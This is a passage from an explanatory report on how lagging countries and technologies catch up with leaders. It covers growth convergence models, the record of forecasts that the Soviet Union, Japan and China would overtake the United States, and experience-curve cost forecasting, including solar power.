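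which is the logistic form when s is 1 and the exponential form when s is −1. As s approaches zero it becomes the logarithmic form. A threshold exists only if s is positive, since diffusion then cannot exceed c/s.

Using schooling in 1960, they estimated s at 2.3 with a constant term in the equation and 3.2 without one. Using average schooling over the period, they estimated it at about 1.2 in both cases. All four estimates are more than two standard errors from −1, the value for the exponential form, so that form can be rejected. The logarithmic form fits better, because none of the estimates differs from its value of zero at the 5% level. The data therefore favour a threshold but do not establish that there is one.

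Their preferred estimate put the threshold at 1.78 years of schooling in 1960. Other specifications gave figures between 1.29 and 2.75 years, and one gave no threshold because its estimate of own progress was negative. Of the 27 countries below 1.78 years, 22 went on to have slower productivity growth than the United States.

| Productivity growth compared with the United States, 1960–95 | Countries below the threshold in 1960 |
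|---|---|
| Slower by more than 1.5 points a year | Cameroon, Central African Republic, Mali, Mozambique, Niger, Senegal, Togo, Zambia |
| Slower by up to 1.5 points a year | Algeria, Bangladesh, El Salvador, Ghana, Guatemala, Honduras, Iran, Jordan, Kenya, Malawi, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Uganda, Zimbabwe |
| Faster | Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Syria |

Botswana, with 1.46 years of schooling, outgrew the United States by 1.7 points a year, more than almost any country in the sample.

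The growth of better-schooled countries supports the threshold less than Benhabib and Spiegel suggest. They write that 49 of the 84 countries outgrew the United States, but their country-by-country figures show only 32 growing faster than the American rate of 1.53%. Of the 56 followers above the threshold, 27 outgrew the United States and 29 did not. Low schooling was a fairly good sign that a country would fall behind, but knowing that a country had adequate schooling barely helped predict whether it would gain on the United States.

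The fitted equation has other weaknesses. It predicts that American productivity grows by about 0.7% a year, less than half the true rate. Matching actual American growth would raise the threshold to about 3.7 years of schooling. The logarithm of schooling is also negative for the 12 countries that averaged less than one year, so the equation predicts that their productivity shrank, which happened in only five of them. Years of schooling may also be a poor measure. Messinis and Ahmed (2010), in *Innovation, technology diffusion and poverty traps*, applied the model to 70 countries between 1970 and 2003 and found that an index of adults' cognitive skills explained technology growth better than existing measures of education.

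By 1995 the estimated threshold had risen to 1.95 years of schooling, because a better-educated leader innovates faster. Only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it, all with productivity at 15% or less of the American level. Most of the countries classed as trapped on the 1960 figures had risen above the threshold by then.

### When the starting point decides

In the logistic equation, whether a country keeps pace depends on its schooling, not its starting gap. In Stokey's model, the starting point also matters. Technology flows in from abroad faster when the gap is wide, when people are well educated relative to the frontier, and when barriers such as tariffs and currency controls are low. Better technology also makes education more productive, so each improves the other.

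With low barriers and enough support for education, a country that starts not too far behind eventually grows at the frontier's rate, at a constant distance from it. Under the same policies, a country that starts too far behind falls to a minimum level of technology that does not depend on the frontier. With high barriers, a country falls to this minimum wherever it starts. Stokey's simulations suggest that lowering barriers works faster than subsidising education, which takes people out of production and takes effect slowly.

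A country can also fall behind again. In the model, a country that raises its barriers again grows slowly for a period, and its income is permanently lower as a result. Stokey lists countries that averaged more than 5% growth per head for 20 years and later lost all their relative gains or more, including Bulgaria, Jamaica, Iran, Gabon and Yugoslavia. Twelve others, including Japan, South Korea, Spain and Israel, also grew that fast for 20 years and had at least 45% of American income in 2006. During the fast growth, a forecaster would have needed to know a country's later policies to tell which group it would end up in.

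Stokey compared income per head in 127 countries with that of the United States in 1960 and in 2008. Few had gained on it, and those that had were almost all in Europe or East Asia. Most of Latin America, Africa and South Asia had lost ground.

### The selection objection

William Baumol used Maddison's estimates for 16 countries in 1986 to argue that productivity had converged strongly since 1870. All 16 were rich by 1979, and J. Bradford De Long replied in 1988 that choosing countries already known to have succeeded had produced much of the result.

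Suppose that income per head is $1,000 in half the world's countries and $3,000 in the other half. In each group, half the countries grow 2.5% a year and the rest 1%, so growth doesn't depend on the starting level. After 100 years, every country has more than $5,000 a head except the slow growers that started at $1,000. A historian who studies only the countries above $5,000 will find that the initially poor ones grew 2.5% a year and the initially rich ones 1.75% on average. Poor countries appear to catch up in this sample because it leaves out the ones that grew slowly.

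De Long instead drew up a list of 22 countries that had been relatively rich in 1870. Japan dropped out, and the additions included Argentina, Chile, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. In this sample, the tendency for poorer countries to grow faster was much weaker, and it disappeared once De Long allowed for plausible errors in the 1870 figures. Such errors create false convergence because a country whose 1870 income is underestimated appears to have started poorer and grown faster than it did.

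Abramovitz had acknowledged both problems. The 16 countries were a biased sample, and a wider one would probably not show the same evening out. Abramovitz also noted that random errors of equal size at both dates would not explain why the spread between countries shrank. This is only a partial defence, because the later figures are more reliable than the early ones.

The evidence still supports convergence within groups of countries. Stokey accepts that Baumol's method was open to criticism but argues that the incomes and growth rates of the rich countries have stayed too close for too long to explain without a shared technology. Durlauf and Quah (1998), in *The New Empirics of Economic Growth*, studied a much wider sample of 122 economies and also found convergence within groups but not overall. Between the early 1960s and the late 1980s, income at the 10th percentile fell from 0.22 to 0.15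 of the world average, while income at the 90th percentile rose from 2.7 to 3.08 times the average. But countries drew closer within the upper and lower clusters. For example, the gap between the 85th and 95th percentiles shrank from 0.98 to 0.59 of the world average.

This fits the threshold idea but doesn't prove it, since countries may also settle at different levels for reasons unrelated to copying. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* (2002) reports strong evidence of diffusion, along with lasting productivity differences due to geography and institutions. Economists call this pattern conditional convergence, in which each country moves toward its own long-run level, not necessarily the leader's.

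### Convergence since the 1990s

Results have changed since the early studies, which mostly used data ending around 1990. *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth* (Parello and Venturini, 2025) reviews newer work that finds unconditional convergence from the mid-1990s, meaning that poorer countries have grown faster on average, before any adjustment for their schools, policies or location. Kremer, Willis and You documented this in 2021. In the same year, Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian estimated that low-income countries were catching up at 0.7% a year, and found that middle-income countries had grown faster than either rich or poor ones.

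Convergence at a rate of 0.7% is slow. If that is the share of the logarithmic income gap that closes each year, the gap halves in about 99 years, compared with 35 years at the 2% that economists had long treated as typical of conditional convergence. A country with a quarter of the leader's income would at first grow about one percentage point a year faster than the leader, and would have about a third of the leader's income after 30 years.

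Parello and Venturini's model gives a reason for the middle-income countries' advantage. Knowledge is embodied in capital, and firms in the follower country must pay a one-off cost to adapt the leader's methods. As the capital gap widens, this cost rises proportionally as a share of output, while the extra profit levels off. Suppose the profit margin is 20%, absorption is moderate (an exponent of one-third), and the cost is 1% of output times the ratio of the leader's capital per worker to the follower's. Adoption is then profitable only if that ratio is between about 1.2 and 11. Above that range, adapting the technology costs too much. Below it, the remaining gain is too small to cover the cost, so the follower grows at the leader's rate but stays somewhat poorer.

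They found that, across 179 economies from 1950 to 2019, a country's capital relative to the American level accounted for much of its long-run growth, but only within limits. Below a lower limit of roughly a quarter of the American level of capital per worker, a country gained nothing from the leader's knowledge. The result held regardless of human capital or innovation, which conflicts with Benhabib and Spiegel, for whom schooling set the threshold. Forecasters who agree that a threshold exists could therefore disagree about which countries are above it.

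## Forecasts that one national economy would overtake another

The longest record of dated catch-up forecasts with known outcomes is for national output. Since 1960, forecasters have expected the Soviet Union, Japan and China to overtake the United States. Each appeared to be growing much faster than the United States at the time. Once the outcome is known, we can check whether the forecaster was wrong about the ratio between the two economies or about their growth rates.

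### The Soviet Union

In the 1961 edition of *Economics*, a popular American textbook, Paul Samuelson estimated that Soviet gross national product (GNP, the value of what a country's residents produce in a year) was about half the American figure and growing faster. A chart projected the GNP of both countries, using a range of growth rates for each. Levy and Peart (2006), in *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status*, read two overtaking years off the chart in each of three editions. Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) gives the range of overtaking years for the 1980 edition.

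| Edition | Earlier overtaking year | Later overtaking year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 | 10 to 28 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 | 18 to 35 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 | 22 to 32 |

In the first three editions, the earlier year is based on the fastest Soviet growth in the range and the slowest American growth, and the later year on the fastest growth for both. Neither allows for slow Soviet growth. But Samuelson noted in 1967 that the United States seemed to have grown at the top of its range since 1960 and the Soviet Union perhaps at the bottom. He blamed the slow Soviet growth on bad weather, poor crops and a shorter working week, and repeated this explanation in the 1970 edition.

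If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one in 1960, where the chart began, the formula gives a required Soviet growth lead of 2.9 percentage points a year to overtake in 1984, or 1.9 points to overtake in 1997. If the ratio was still a half in 1980, the dates in that year's edition required leads of 3.2 and 2.2 points, so the forecast assumed a slightly larger lead even after twenty years without any relative gain.

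A rival textbook by Campbell McConnell had the same problem. It put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963 and Soviet growth at two to three times the American rate. If the United States grew 3% a year and the Soviet Union 6%, the ratio of Soviet to American output would have risen from 50% to 109% by 1990. McConnell's 1990 edition still put it at half. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found this contradiction across the textbooks of the period, which for two decades reported faster Soviet growth but a constant ratio, so the growth rates were wrong even before anyone used them to forecast.

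Levy and Peart's explanation is that economists had only one model of central planning. In that model, the Soviet economy was about as efficient as the American one and invested more, so it had to grow faster, and economists could not drop the forecast without dropping the theory. Textbooks by Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, both further left than Samuelson, avoided the mistake, which counts against political sympathy as the main cause. De Long, who criticised Baumol's convergence result, has defended the forecasts as a reasonable use of the Solow model, the standard account of growth through investment. Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* disputes this defence point by point. In the Solow model, extra investment raises growth only for a time, because each additional machine adds less than the one before, so even this theory did not justify projecting a constant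 Soviet growth advantage for 30 years.

### Japan

Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist, published *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* in 1970. According to Aliber (2002), in *Japan*, Kahn expected Japanese GNP to double by 1975 and again by 1980, and to grow by an average of 9% a year until 2000, when it would be nearly 16 times its 1970 level. Growth of 9% a year for 30 years would actually multiply GNP by 13. Kahn did allow for some slowing, since doubling twice in a decade requires growth of 15% a year, and reaching 16 times the 1970 level by 2000 would then require only 7%.

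Kahn's forecast was also conditional. In an extract printed in The Press (1970), he argued that Japan would become the third most important power if it kept up something like its growth of the previous 20 years for at least another decade. Others just extrapolated current growth. A 1970 broadcast reproduced in *Some Thoughts on the Times* (2017) retells Kahn's story of a lunch with a Tokyo banker, whose research assistant calculated that at the current rate Japan would pass Russia in 1979 and later the United States.

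Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, date the end of Japan's rapid growth to 1970, the year Kahn's book came out. Growth in output per head fell then from 9.0% to 3.4% a year, and after 1991 it fell to 0.6%. At these rates, output per head in 2000 was about 2.1 times its 1970 level, and population growth raises the multiple for total output to about 2.6. Kahn's figure was six times too high. At market exchange rates, Japanese output peaked at about 70% of American output in 1995, when the yen was exceptionally strong.

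Japan best fits the pattern of growth slowing as the gap closes, since it had already adopted much of what the leader had to offer by the time its growth slowed. But it is weaker evidence about forecasters than its reputation suggests. Ezra Vogel's *Japan as Number One*, a best-seller of the late 1970s, is often remembered as a forecast that Japan would overtake the leader, but Asia Sentinel's *Can Japan Return to No. 1?* points out that the book made no such prediction about output.

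### China

In 2003 Goldman Sachs, the American investment bank, forecast that China's economy would overtake that of the United States around 2040. It later moved the date to 2027, a forecast that Investment Week's *Can China overtake the US as world's leading economy?* attributes to the bank's economist Jim O'Neill. In 2011 the accounting firm PwC forecast 2030, according to The EurAsian Times. The Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a London consultancy, has revised its date almost every December. DW's *Chinese economy to overtake US by 2028* (2020) reported that Cebr had brought the date forward by five years because of the pandemic. A year later Cebr moved it back to 2030 because American growth had been faster than expected. Rapp and O'Keefe (2022) charted the 2030 date in *This chart shows how China will soar past the U.S*.

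Later editions gave 2036, according to Lenz's *When will China's GDP overtake the US?* (2026), and 2037, according to Commersant's *The richest country in the world by 2038 revealed*, which cites China's property slump and ageing population. Improve the News' *Will the Chinese GDP overtake the US and if so by when* collects dated forecasts by Goldman Sachs and the ratings company S&P Global. The most recent date, from Cebr's *World Economic League Table 2026* (2025), is earlier than the one Cebr gave the year before, mainly because Cebr had become more pessimistic about the United States.

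| Forecast made | Forecaster | Overtaking year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Goldman Sachs | about 2040 | 37 |
| about 2010 | Goldman Sachs | 2027 | 17 |
| 2011 | PwC | 2030 | 19 |
| December 2019 | Cebr | 2033 | 14 |
| December 2020 | Cebr | 2028 | 8 |
| December 2021 | Cebr | 2030 | 9 |
| December 2022 | Goldman Sachs | about 2035 | 13 |
| December 2022 | Cebr | 2036 | 14 |
| December 2023 | Cebr | 2037 | 14 |
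| April 2024 | S&P Global | 2046 if China grows 4% a year, otherwise 2038 | 22 or 14 |
| December 2024 | Cebr | later than 2045 | more than 21 |
| December 2025 | Cebr | 2045 | 20 |

FocusEconomics forecasts that in 2026 gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything produced in a country) will be $20.2 trillion in China and $32.1 trillion in the United States, the latter figure as quoted in Legit.ng's *US, China Lead Top 10 Strongest Economies in 2026*. China's GDP would then be 63% of the US level, down from about three-quarters in 2021, which leaves it too far behind to overtake the United States in 2027 or 2028.

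Slower Chinese growth explains little of this. According to Fortune (2021), the 2028 forecast assumed that China would grow 5.7% a year until 2025 and 4.5% a year after that, while the United States grew 1.9% a year from 2022 to 2024 and then 1.6%. Cebr's latest figures imply that China grew about 5.4% a year between 2020 and 2025. American growth differed more from the forecast, at about 2.7% a year from 2022 to 2024.

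Prices and exchange rates mattered more, because the forecasts compare output in current dollars. The Chinese figures below come from Cebr's estimates and the American ones from the national accounts.

| Change from 2020 to 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Output at constant prices | +30% | +18% |
| Prices, converted into dollars | −1% | +22% |
| Output in current dollars | +29% | +44% |

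Real growth alone would have raised the ratio of Chinese to American GDP from 71% to about 78%. The ratio instead fell to 63% because American prices rose by a fifth while Chinese prices barely moved and the yuan lost about 4% against the dollar. The forecast that China would overtake the United States in 2028 had required Chinese prices in dollars to rise about 1% a year faster than American ones, because the growth rates it assumed would have closed the gap in about 2031 at the earliest.

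Population has so far had a small direct effect. Cebr's figures for total and per-head output imply that China's population will fall by about 4% between 2025 and 2040, reducing annual growth by a quarter of a point. Ageing matters more in the longer run because the workforce shrinks faster than the population. Capital Economics, a London consultancy, expects the shrinking workforce and slower productivity growth to keep China from overtaking, according to The EurAsian Times. In OECD scenarios described by ThePrint's *China's growing GDP won't change the fact that the only currency*, China's share of world output peaks in the 2030s and then declines, so any lead it gains could be temporary.

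Revisions to income data can also change a forecast. Compilers regularly revise the Penn World Table, a standard database of national incomes. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2013), in *Growth Slowdowns Redux*, report that one version put China's 2007 income per head at $8,511 and a later version put its 2010 income per head at only $7,129, although China had grown fast in between.

Those figures use purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same price in every country and so removes most exchange-rate effects. On this measure China has already overtaken the United States. GlobalCapital's *China to overtake US as top economy by 2016* reported the OECD's 2012 forecast, which was roughly right. Cebr's estimate of $29,191 per head implies Chinese output of about $41 trillion in 2025, a third more than American output. A forecast of overtaking that is nearly correct on this measure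 can be wrong by decades on another.

### How little past growth predicts

Pritchett and Summers tested the assumption behind all these forecasts, that countries keep their growth rates. They used the Penn World Table to calculate growth in output per head for each decade since 1950 in up to 142 countries. The correlation between growth in one decade and growth in the next was between 0.24 and 0.36, and growth in the 1970s had no correlation with growth in the 2000s. An extra percentage point of growth in one decade went with only 0.2 to 0.4 of an extra point in the next, so growth moved most of the way back to the world average of about 2% a year.

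Extending a growth rate works well when the rate is average. A forecaster in 1910 who extended Denmark's growth rate at the time, 1.9% a year, could have predicted its income in 2010 to within about 1%. Forecasts of overtaking depend on a follower growing much faster than average, and growth that fast is the least likely to stay constant.

Pritchett and Summers also listed every episode since 1950 in which a country's output per head grew more than 6% a year for at least eight years. They found 28, of which 21 had ended by 2010. Growth slowed by 2 to 13 percentage points in 19 of the 21 and sped up in the other two, South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991. The median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, almost exactly the world average. China's run of 33 years was the longest on record, just ahead of Taiwan's 32.

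They conclude that slowdowns are more often sudden than gradual, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that slowdowns are large. The method divides each country's history into periods of steady growth separated by breaks, so it represents a gradual slowdown as one or more sudden steps. It also ignores small changes in the growth rate.

China's growth has not stopped suddenly since the paper appeared. Pritchett and Summers's regressions predicted growth per head of 5.0% a year from 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% over the following decade. Extrapolating the growth of the 2000s gave 9.7%. Cebr's figures imply about 5.4% a year between 2015 and 2025. The regression forecast of 5.0% was slightly too low, but it was much closer than the extrapolation and closer than the 7% that many forecasters then considered cautious.

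Regression to the mean is a statistical regularity and does not depend on the distance to the leader. Pritchett and Summers said they were far more confident that growth would slow than about why it would. They suggested that firms in countries without reliable law invest relying on their connections, and may stop when power changes hands. They noted that growth then slowed in 21 of the 22 countries that moved quickly to democracy after above-average growth. But most fast growers slow anyway, so this is weak evidence that democracy slowed growth.

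### Is there a danger zone at middle income?

Some economists think that fast-growing economies tend to stall at a particular level of income, a pattern often called the middle-income trap. If so, the laggard's own income would be a useful warning sign of a slowdown. In *When Fast-Growing Economies Slow Down* (2012), Eichengreen, Park and Shin looked for countries whose growth per head averaged at least 3.5% a year over seven years, then fell by at least two percentage points over the next seven. They counted only slowdowns at incomes above $10,000 per head, in 2005 dollars at purchasing power parity. The slowdowns came at around $17,000 on average, a level they expected China to reach by 2015 or soon after. Growth fell on average from 5.6% to 2.1%.

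With three more years of data and a revised database, the 2013 paper found that slowdowns clustered at incomes of $10,000–11,000 and $15,000–16,000 and averaged 3.6 percentage points. Some of the earlier cases disappeared, including Chile and Malaysia in the mid-1990s. South Korea's main slowdown moved from 1997, when its income was $17,843, to 1989, when it was $10,570. Austria in 1960 and Mexico in 1980 joined the list only because the revision raised their incomes to just above $10,000. The method excludes slowdowns at incomes below $10,000, so the lower cluster may partly reflect that cut-off.

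The other findings are more useful to a forecaster. Slowdowns were more likely after very fast growth and in countries with an older population, a high investment rate or an undervalued currency. They were less likely in countries where more people had secondary or university education and where high-technology goods made up a larger share of exports. Several countries slowed twice, including Japan, in the early 1970s and again in the early 1990s.

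Pritchett and Summers object that a country's growth rate matters much more than its income for the risk of a slowdown. They estimated the chance that a country is at or near a slowdown in a given year. With average growth, this chance was 4.5% at China's 2011 income and peaked at 5.7% at $20,000. At China's 2011 income and actual growth rate, it was 14.4%.

China did slow at roughly the time expected in the 2012 paper. Cebr's figures imply that growth fell from about 7.7% a year in 2010–15 to 5.8% in 2015–20. Official forecasts at the time were too high. Eichengreen noted in 2011 that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected growth above 9% through 2016. But the timing supports both explanations, because by then China had also been growing fast for more than 30 years. Eichengreen (2024) now cites the natural tendency of fast growers to slow as a major factor in the slowdown, alongside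 weaker productivity growth and rising debt.

### When the follower kept going

Forecasters have also underestimated growth. In 1960 Prime Minister Hayato Ikeda said that Japan's GNP would double within the decade, which requires growth of 7% a year. Many people were sceptical, but output tripled, according to a report from the early 1970s published by the Nautilus Institute (2012). The 2003 Goldman Sachs forecast predicted that China would pass Japan around 2015, and China did so in 2010. In 2001 Gordon Chang's *The Coming Collapse of China* predicted that the Chinese state would collapse in five to ten years. Pritchett and Summers recall a general pessimism about Africa in the early 2000s, shortly before African countries came to make up most of the fastest-growing countries.

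A forecaster who relied on regression to the mean would have made similar mistakes. The table compares two simple rules at dates when growth changed. One assumes that the old rate continues, and the other assumes that the gap between the old rate and a world average of 2% shrinks to a third of its size. All growth rates are per head and come from Pritchett and Summers.

| Country and year of change | Growth before | Rule: keep a third of the lead | Growth after |
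|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1970 | 9.0% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Brazil, 1980 | 5.2% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| South Korea, 1982 | 6.3% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| China, 1991 | 7.6% | 3.9% | 8.6% |
| Taiwan, 1994 | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.5% |

The cautious rule, applied to China in 1991, would have understated income in 2010 by a factor of 2.3, while continuing the old growth rate would have understated it by only about a fifth. For South Korea, the cautious rule's forecast was a third too low after nine years.

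Over the 21 completed episodes of very fast growth, the cautious rule is more accurate than the constant rate in all but these two, though it still overestimates growth in 15 of the other 19. This comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because nobody knows in advance when an episode will end. Regression to the mean gives a good estimate of how much growth will fall, but a poor estimate of when. A forecaster who had applied the rule to Taiwan in 1972, ten years into its boom, would have been wrong for the next 22 years.

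### Size and direction of the error

Forecasts that a country would overtake the United States in current dollars have nearly always been too early, often by decades. The earlier date in Samuelson's textbook was 18 years later in the 1980 edition than in the 1961 edition, so the expected wait hardly changed, as happens when a gap shrinks by a constant percentage. Cebr's forecast date moved 17 years later between 2020 and 2025.

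Three countries are a small sample, and forecasters chose them because they were growing fast. Part of the consistent error is therefore the ordinary return to average growth after an exceptional period. The forecasts for China are also not independent of one another, because the same inflation and exchange rate affected all of them. Even if the three countries were a random sample, no successes in three attempts would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 63%. If GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, China counts as a success, and the record is one in three.

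The forecasts also went wrong or changed for different reasons. The Soviet growth figures were wrong, Japan slowed after closing much of the gap, and most of the recent change in the date forecast for China to overtake the United States came from changes in prices. Only Japan's case clearly supports a forecast in which growth falls as the follower approaches the leader. China's income per head is still only about a third of the American level at purchasing power parity, so it should have plenty left to copy.

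The larger sample of countries gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Pritchett and Summers's regression for 20-year growth has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points a year. With Chinese output at 63% of American output in dollars, overtaking in 2045 requires Chinese output to grow about 2.4 points a year faster in dollar terms. If this growth lead is 1.6 points larger, the date becomes 2038, and if it is 1.6 points smaller, 2084.

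## Experience curves and progress that depends on how much has been made

Manufacturing is easier to study than national growth because one countable quantity, the number of units made so far, predicts how fast costs will fall. National growth slows for many reasons, and economists often disagree about which one mattered. On an experience curve, a laggard's speed depends on its own past output, rather than on its distance from the leader as in the gap equation.

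### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built. The relationship is now called Wright's law:

cost = c0·Q^(−b)

The experience curve gives the cost of a unit as c0 × Q^(−b), where Q is cumulative output, c0 is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, which is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). For a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.322. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses both formulas to project the cost of parts for future fusion power plants.

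Taking logarithms gives ln(cost) = ln(c0) − b·ln(Q), so cost falls at b times the growth rate of cumulative output, Q. A factory that makes q units a year increases Q by a fraction q/Q a year, so its cost falls by a fraction of about b·q/Q a year. If q is constant, the yearly percentage improvement is inversely proportional to Q.

Suppose a factory has made one unit, makes one more each year, and has a learning rate of 20%.

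| Year | Cumulative output | Cost (share of start) | Fall in cost that year | Cost if it fell 20% every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | – | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 4 | 64% | 8.8% | 51% |
| 7 | 8 | 51% | 4.2% | 21% |
| 15 | 16 | 41% | 2.1% | 3.5% |

A forecaster who assumed that the cost would keep falling at its first-year rate would expect it to reach 21% of its starting level after seven years. It actually takes 127 years, because the factory must double its cumulative output seven times.

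### When output grows exponentially

To cut its cost by 20% every year, the factory would have to double its cumulative output every year, making 64 units in the seventh year. More generally, if cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, cost falls at the steady rate b·g under Wright's law. A forecaster looking only at the cost would see a constant yearly rate of decline, which researchers call a generalised Moore's law, after the trend in computer chips. Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979.

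Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated the learning rate, the growth of cumulative output and the yearly fall in cost for 51 products. The fourth column below multiplies b by the growth of output, and the last gives the observed fall in cost.

| Product | Learning rate | Growth of cumulative output per year | Yearly fall in cost implied by Wright's law | Observed yearly fall |
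|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 79% | 39% | 39% |
| DRAM (memory chips) | 38% | 89% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 23% | 37% | 11% | 11% |
| Beer | 15% | 16% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 10% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 43% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

Years when output jumped or fell do little to distinguish the two laws, because cumulative output includes all earlier years and such swings barely affect its growth. By Lafond and colleagues' formula, if production grows 10% a year on average and that rate typically varies by ten percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative output varies by only about two percentage points. Decades of data on a growing industry can therefore fit both laws almost equally well, although they imply very different costs once growth stops.

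### How well the curves forecast

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a law only to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. This produced 37,745 forecast errors.

| Law | Cost depends on | Result |
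|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative output | Best forecasts overall |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative output up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Nearly as good, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | This year's output | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's output and earlier cumulative output | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative output | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

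The differences between the first five laws were small. Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus law from the final comparison because its errors were large and inconsistent. Fitting that law requires estimating the separate effects of time and experience from data in which the two move together. Errors grew at a similar rate with the forecast horizon for all the laws, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

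These were errors in a single best guess. Lafond and colleagues instead calculated in advance how large the errors should be, extending a method that Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had applied to constant yearly declines. The variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is roughly

σ²·(τ + τ²/m),

where σ is the size of the random yearly changes, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes the forecaster has seen. The first term covers future shocks, which add up. The second covers the error in the estimated trend, which the forecast repeats every year and which soon dominates when the record is short.

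The formula, applied to 41 years of solar module prices and allowing for some carry-over of shocks from one year to the next, gives a central forecast of 30% of the starting price after ten years. The 95% range is about 9% to 97%. With only six years of data and the same volatility, the variance would be more than twice as large.

Lafond and colleagues tested the formula on their 51 products, using six years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the formula predicted. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than a constant yearly decline, even though they gave it the true figures for later output, which no real forecaster would have.

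Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied the method to energy in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. For solar power, wind power and batteries, most later costs were within the 95% forecast range. Forecasts were poorer for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water and have a short, volatile cost record.

All these tests cover technologies that were already improving. Lafond and colleagues, for example, excluded products without a significant rate of improvement. Way and colleagues note that the vast majority of technologies show no long-run fall in cost. Coal, oil and gas cost about the same after inflation as they did 140 years ago, carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Forecasters therefore cannot use these tests to judge whether a new technology will have an experience curve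 at all.

### Experience, time and scale

Cumulative output is correlated with other things that cut costs. Larger factories often have lower unit costs, firms that sell more can spend more on research, and material prices change. Causation can also run the other way, because a cheaper product sells more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a simulation in which cost depended only on time and demand responded to price. A standard regression on the simulated data wrongly found an effect of experience.

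Of the six laws compared, Goddard's attributes all progress to the size of annual output. Its long-range forecasts were about as good as those of Wright's law, so economies of scale probably account for much of the pattern. But it did worse at short horizons, which suggests that past output adds some information. Nagy and colleagues could not test this better because annual production rarely fell much in their data.

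*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American military production during the Second World War, when the armed forces bought weapons because they needed them, with little regard to price. Output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so experience did not grow in step with time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less throughout.

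The researchers collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with overall cost changes for more than 500 products and price indices for ten categories of contract. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend that would have continued without it. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), gives the same rough split. The effect of experience varied a lot between products.

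"Experience" in that study covers anything that grows with a product's cumulative output, including research and investment in machinery as well as practice. The difference matters for a laggard, which may be able to buy machines sooner than it can gain practice. In earlier work on the Liberty cargo ships, Peter Thompson found that extra capital explained most of the rise in labour productivity, which others had credited to learning. Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped rising when production slowed. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find that pattern in their wider data.

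### Solar power, the laggard that forecasters underestimated

For decades solar power was the laggard and fossil fuels the leader, and the real price of fossil fuels had no long-run trend. Suppose a new technology has a learning rate of 20% and costs three times as much as an old one whose cost is constant. To match the old one's cost, its cumulative output must grow by a factor of 3^(1/0.322), or about 30. This takes ten years if cumulative output grows 40% a year, but 73 years if annual output stays at its first-year level. The cost falls by 10% in the first year in both cases, so the forecast depends almost entirely on assumed future output.

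The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, repeatedly projected in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that yearly solar additions would stay roughly constant. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions with actual installations. Each edition started from the latest figure and again projected little change, even though the previous projection had just proved too low. A review of every edition from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that the agency had projected total energy demand fairly accurately but had largely underestimated solar power.

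Commercial forecasters made the same mistake. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast in 2019 that yearly installations would peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts (GW) through 2024, but the industry installed about 135 GW in 2020. Installations in 2025 passed 600 GW and brought the world total to about 2,800 GW, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

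Cost projections were also too high. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine teams whose models inform international climate policy. On average, the teams expected the cost of installing a solar system to fall 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none expected as much as 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year, reaching about 20% of its 2010 level by 2020, compared with 77% under the average projection. In 2010, Farmer, one of Way's co-authors, and a colleague had made a far more accurate forecast using a simple version of Wright's law.

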